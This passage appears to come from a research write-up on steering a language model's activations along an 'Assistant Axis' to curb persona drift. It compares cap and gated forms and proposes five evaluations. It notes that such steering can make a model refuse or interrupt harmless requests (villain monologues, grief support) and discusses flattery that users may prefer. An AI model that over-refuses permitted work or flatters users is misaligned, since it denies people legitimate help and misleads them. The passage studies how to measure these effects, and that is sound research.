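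The bell-curve model from earlier sections can predict the effect, with the average rise in drifted tokens' projections standing in for the persona effect. Ordinary tokens' projections have standard deviation s, and drifted tokens' projections average 2s lower. In this example, the gate catches 90 percent of drifted turns and fires by mistake on 5 percent of ordinary ones. Every form in the table raises drifted tokens' projections by 1.08s on average.

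| Form | Setting | Ordinary tokens changed | Average change, all ordinary tokens | Average change, changed tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | push of 1.08s | 100% | 1.08s | 1.08s |
| Cap | floor 1s below the ordinary average | 16% | 0.08s | 0.53s |
| Gated push | push of 1.20s when the gate fires | 5% | 0.06s | 1.20s |
| Gated cap | floor 0.86s below the average when the gate fires | 1% | 0.005s | 0.55s |

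The cap and the gated push have almost the same average footprint, although the gated push concentrates it in one reply out of 20.

This ranking does not hold for requested role-play. If role-play projections are distributed like drifted ones and the gate depends only on the projection, all four forms would move role-play tokens by 1.08s on average, because the projection does not distinguish the two cases. To leave a requested pirate character unchanged, the gate would also have to depend on what the user asked for.

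With the settings frozen, five measurements cover most of what could go wrong.

1. **Firing rate on ordinary text.** Count the share of tokens that the cap changes, or the share of turns on which the gate fires, separately for tasks, fiction, emotional support and talk about the model. An overall rate can mislead. If a tenth of the text is role-play at the drifted position, the cap in the table changes ordinary text by 0.18s on average, and about 60 percent of that change falls on the role-play. Other languages also need their own count, since an English threshold can misfire on normal replies in them. The main text of Lu and colleagues gives no firing rate.

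2. **Size of the change per token.** Report the average push over all tokens, as Meek and colleagues did, along with the average over changed tokens only, both as a fraction of the typical activation length. When the cap covers several layers, add up the pushes across them. Lu and colleagues describe how their cap works but do not report this number in the main text either.

3. **Benchmark change.** Run the same questions with and without steering, and judge the result by the lower confidence limit of the difference, as Raj did. Include at least one test that played no part in choosing the setting, and at least one that requires long written answers. This is the one measurement on the list that Lu and colleagues made for their cap, though not for additive steering.

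4. **Unneeded refusals.** Use harmless requests that sound alarming, and add harmless requests for a villain's monologue, comfort after a bereavement, or a view on machine consciousness. Partial refusals count too, such as a story that stops to remind the reader that an AI wrote it. One hundred prompts are too few. If refusals rose from 2 to 5 percent, that would be three extra refusals, which chance could easily produce, whereas 1,000 prompts would make the rise clear. Lu and colleagues report refusals under steering only for jailbreaks. The rise in refusals that Lowet and Kurzeja found on harmless prompts is a good reason to run this test on the Assistant Axis.

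5. **Blind preference.** Show raters the steered and the unsteered reply to the same message, in random order and without labels, and record which one they prefer. Detecting a fall in the steered model's win rate from 50 to 45 percent takes about 800 pairs. Report the share of identical replies as well, because a cap that changes few words will produce many ties, and the ties will hide any damage in the rest. The closest published test is the judge model that Herbster and colleagues used to compare ordinary answers, but their vectors targeted toxicity and other single traits. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison for the Assistant Axis, with human raters or with a model.

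Users often like flattery, so raters might prefer an uncapped reply for its flattery, which the cap is meant to prevent. The test should use only conversations in which the unsteered model behaved acceptably, and the emotional ones should be rated by people who can tell comfort from indulgence, such as counselors.
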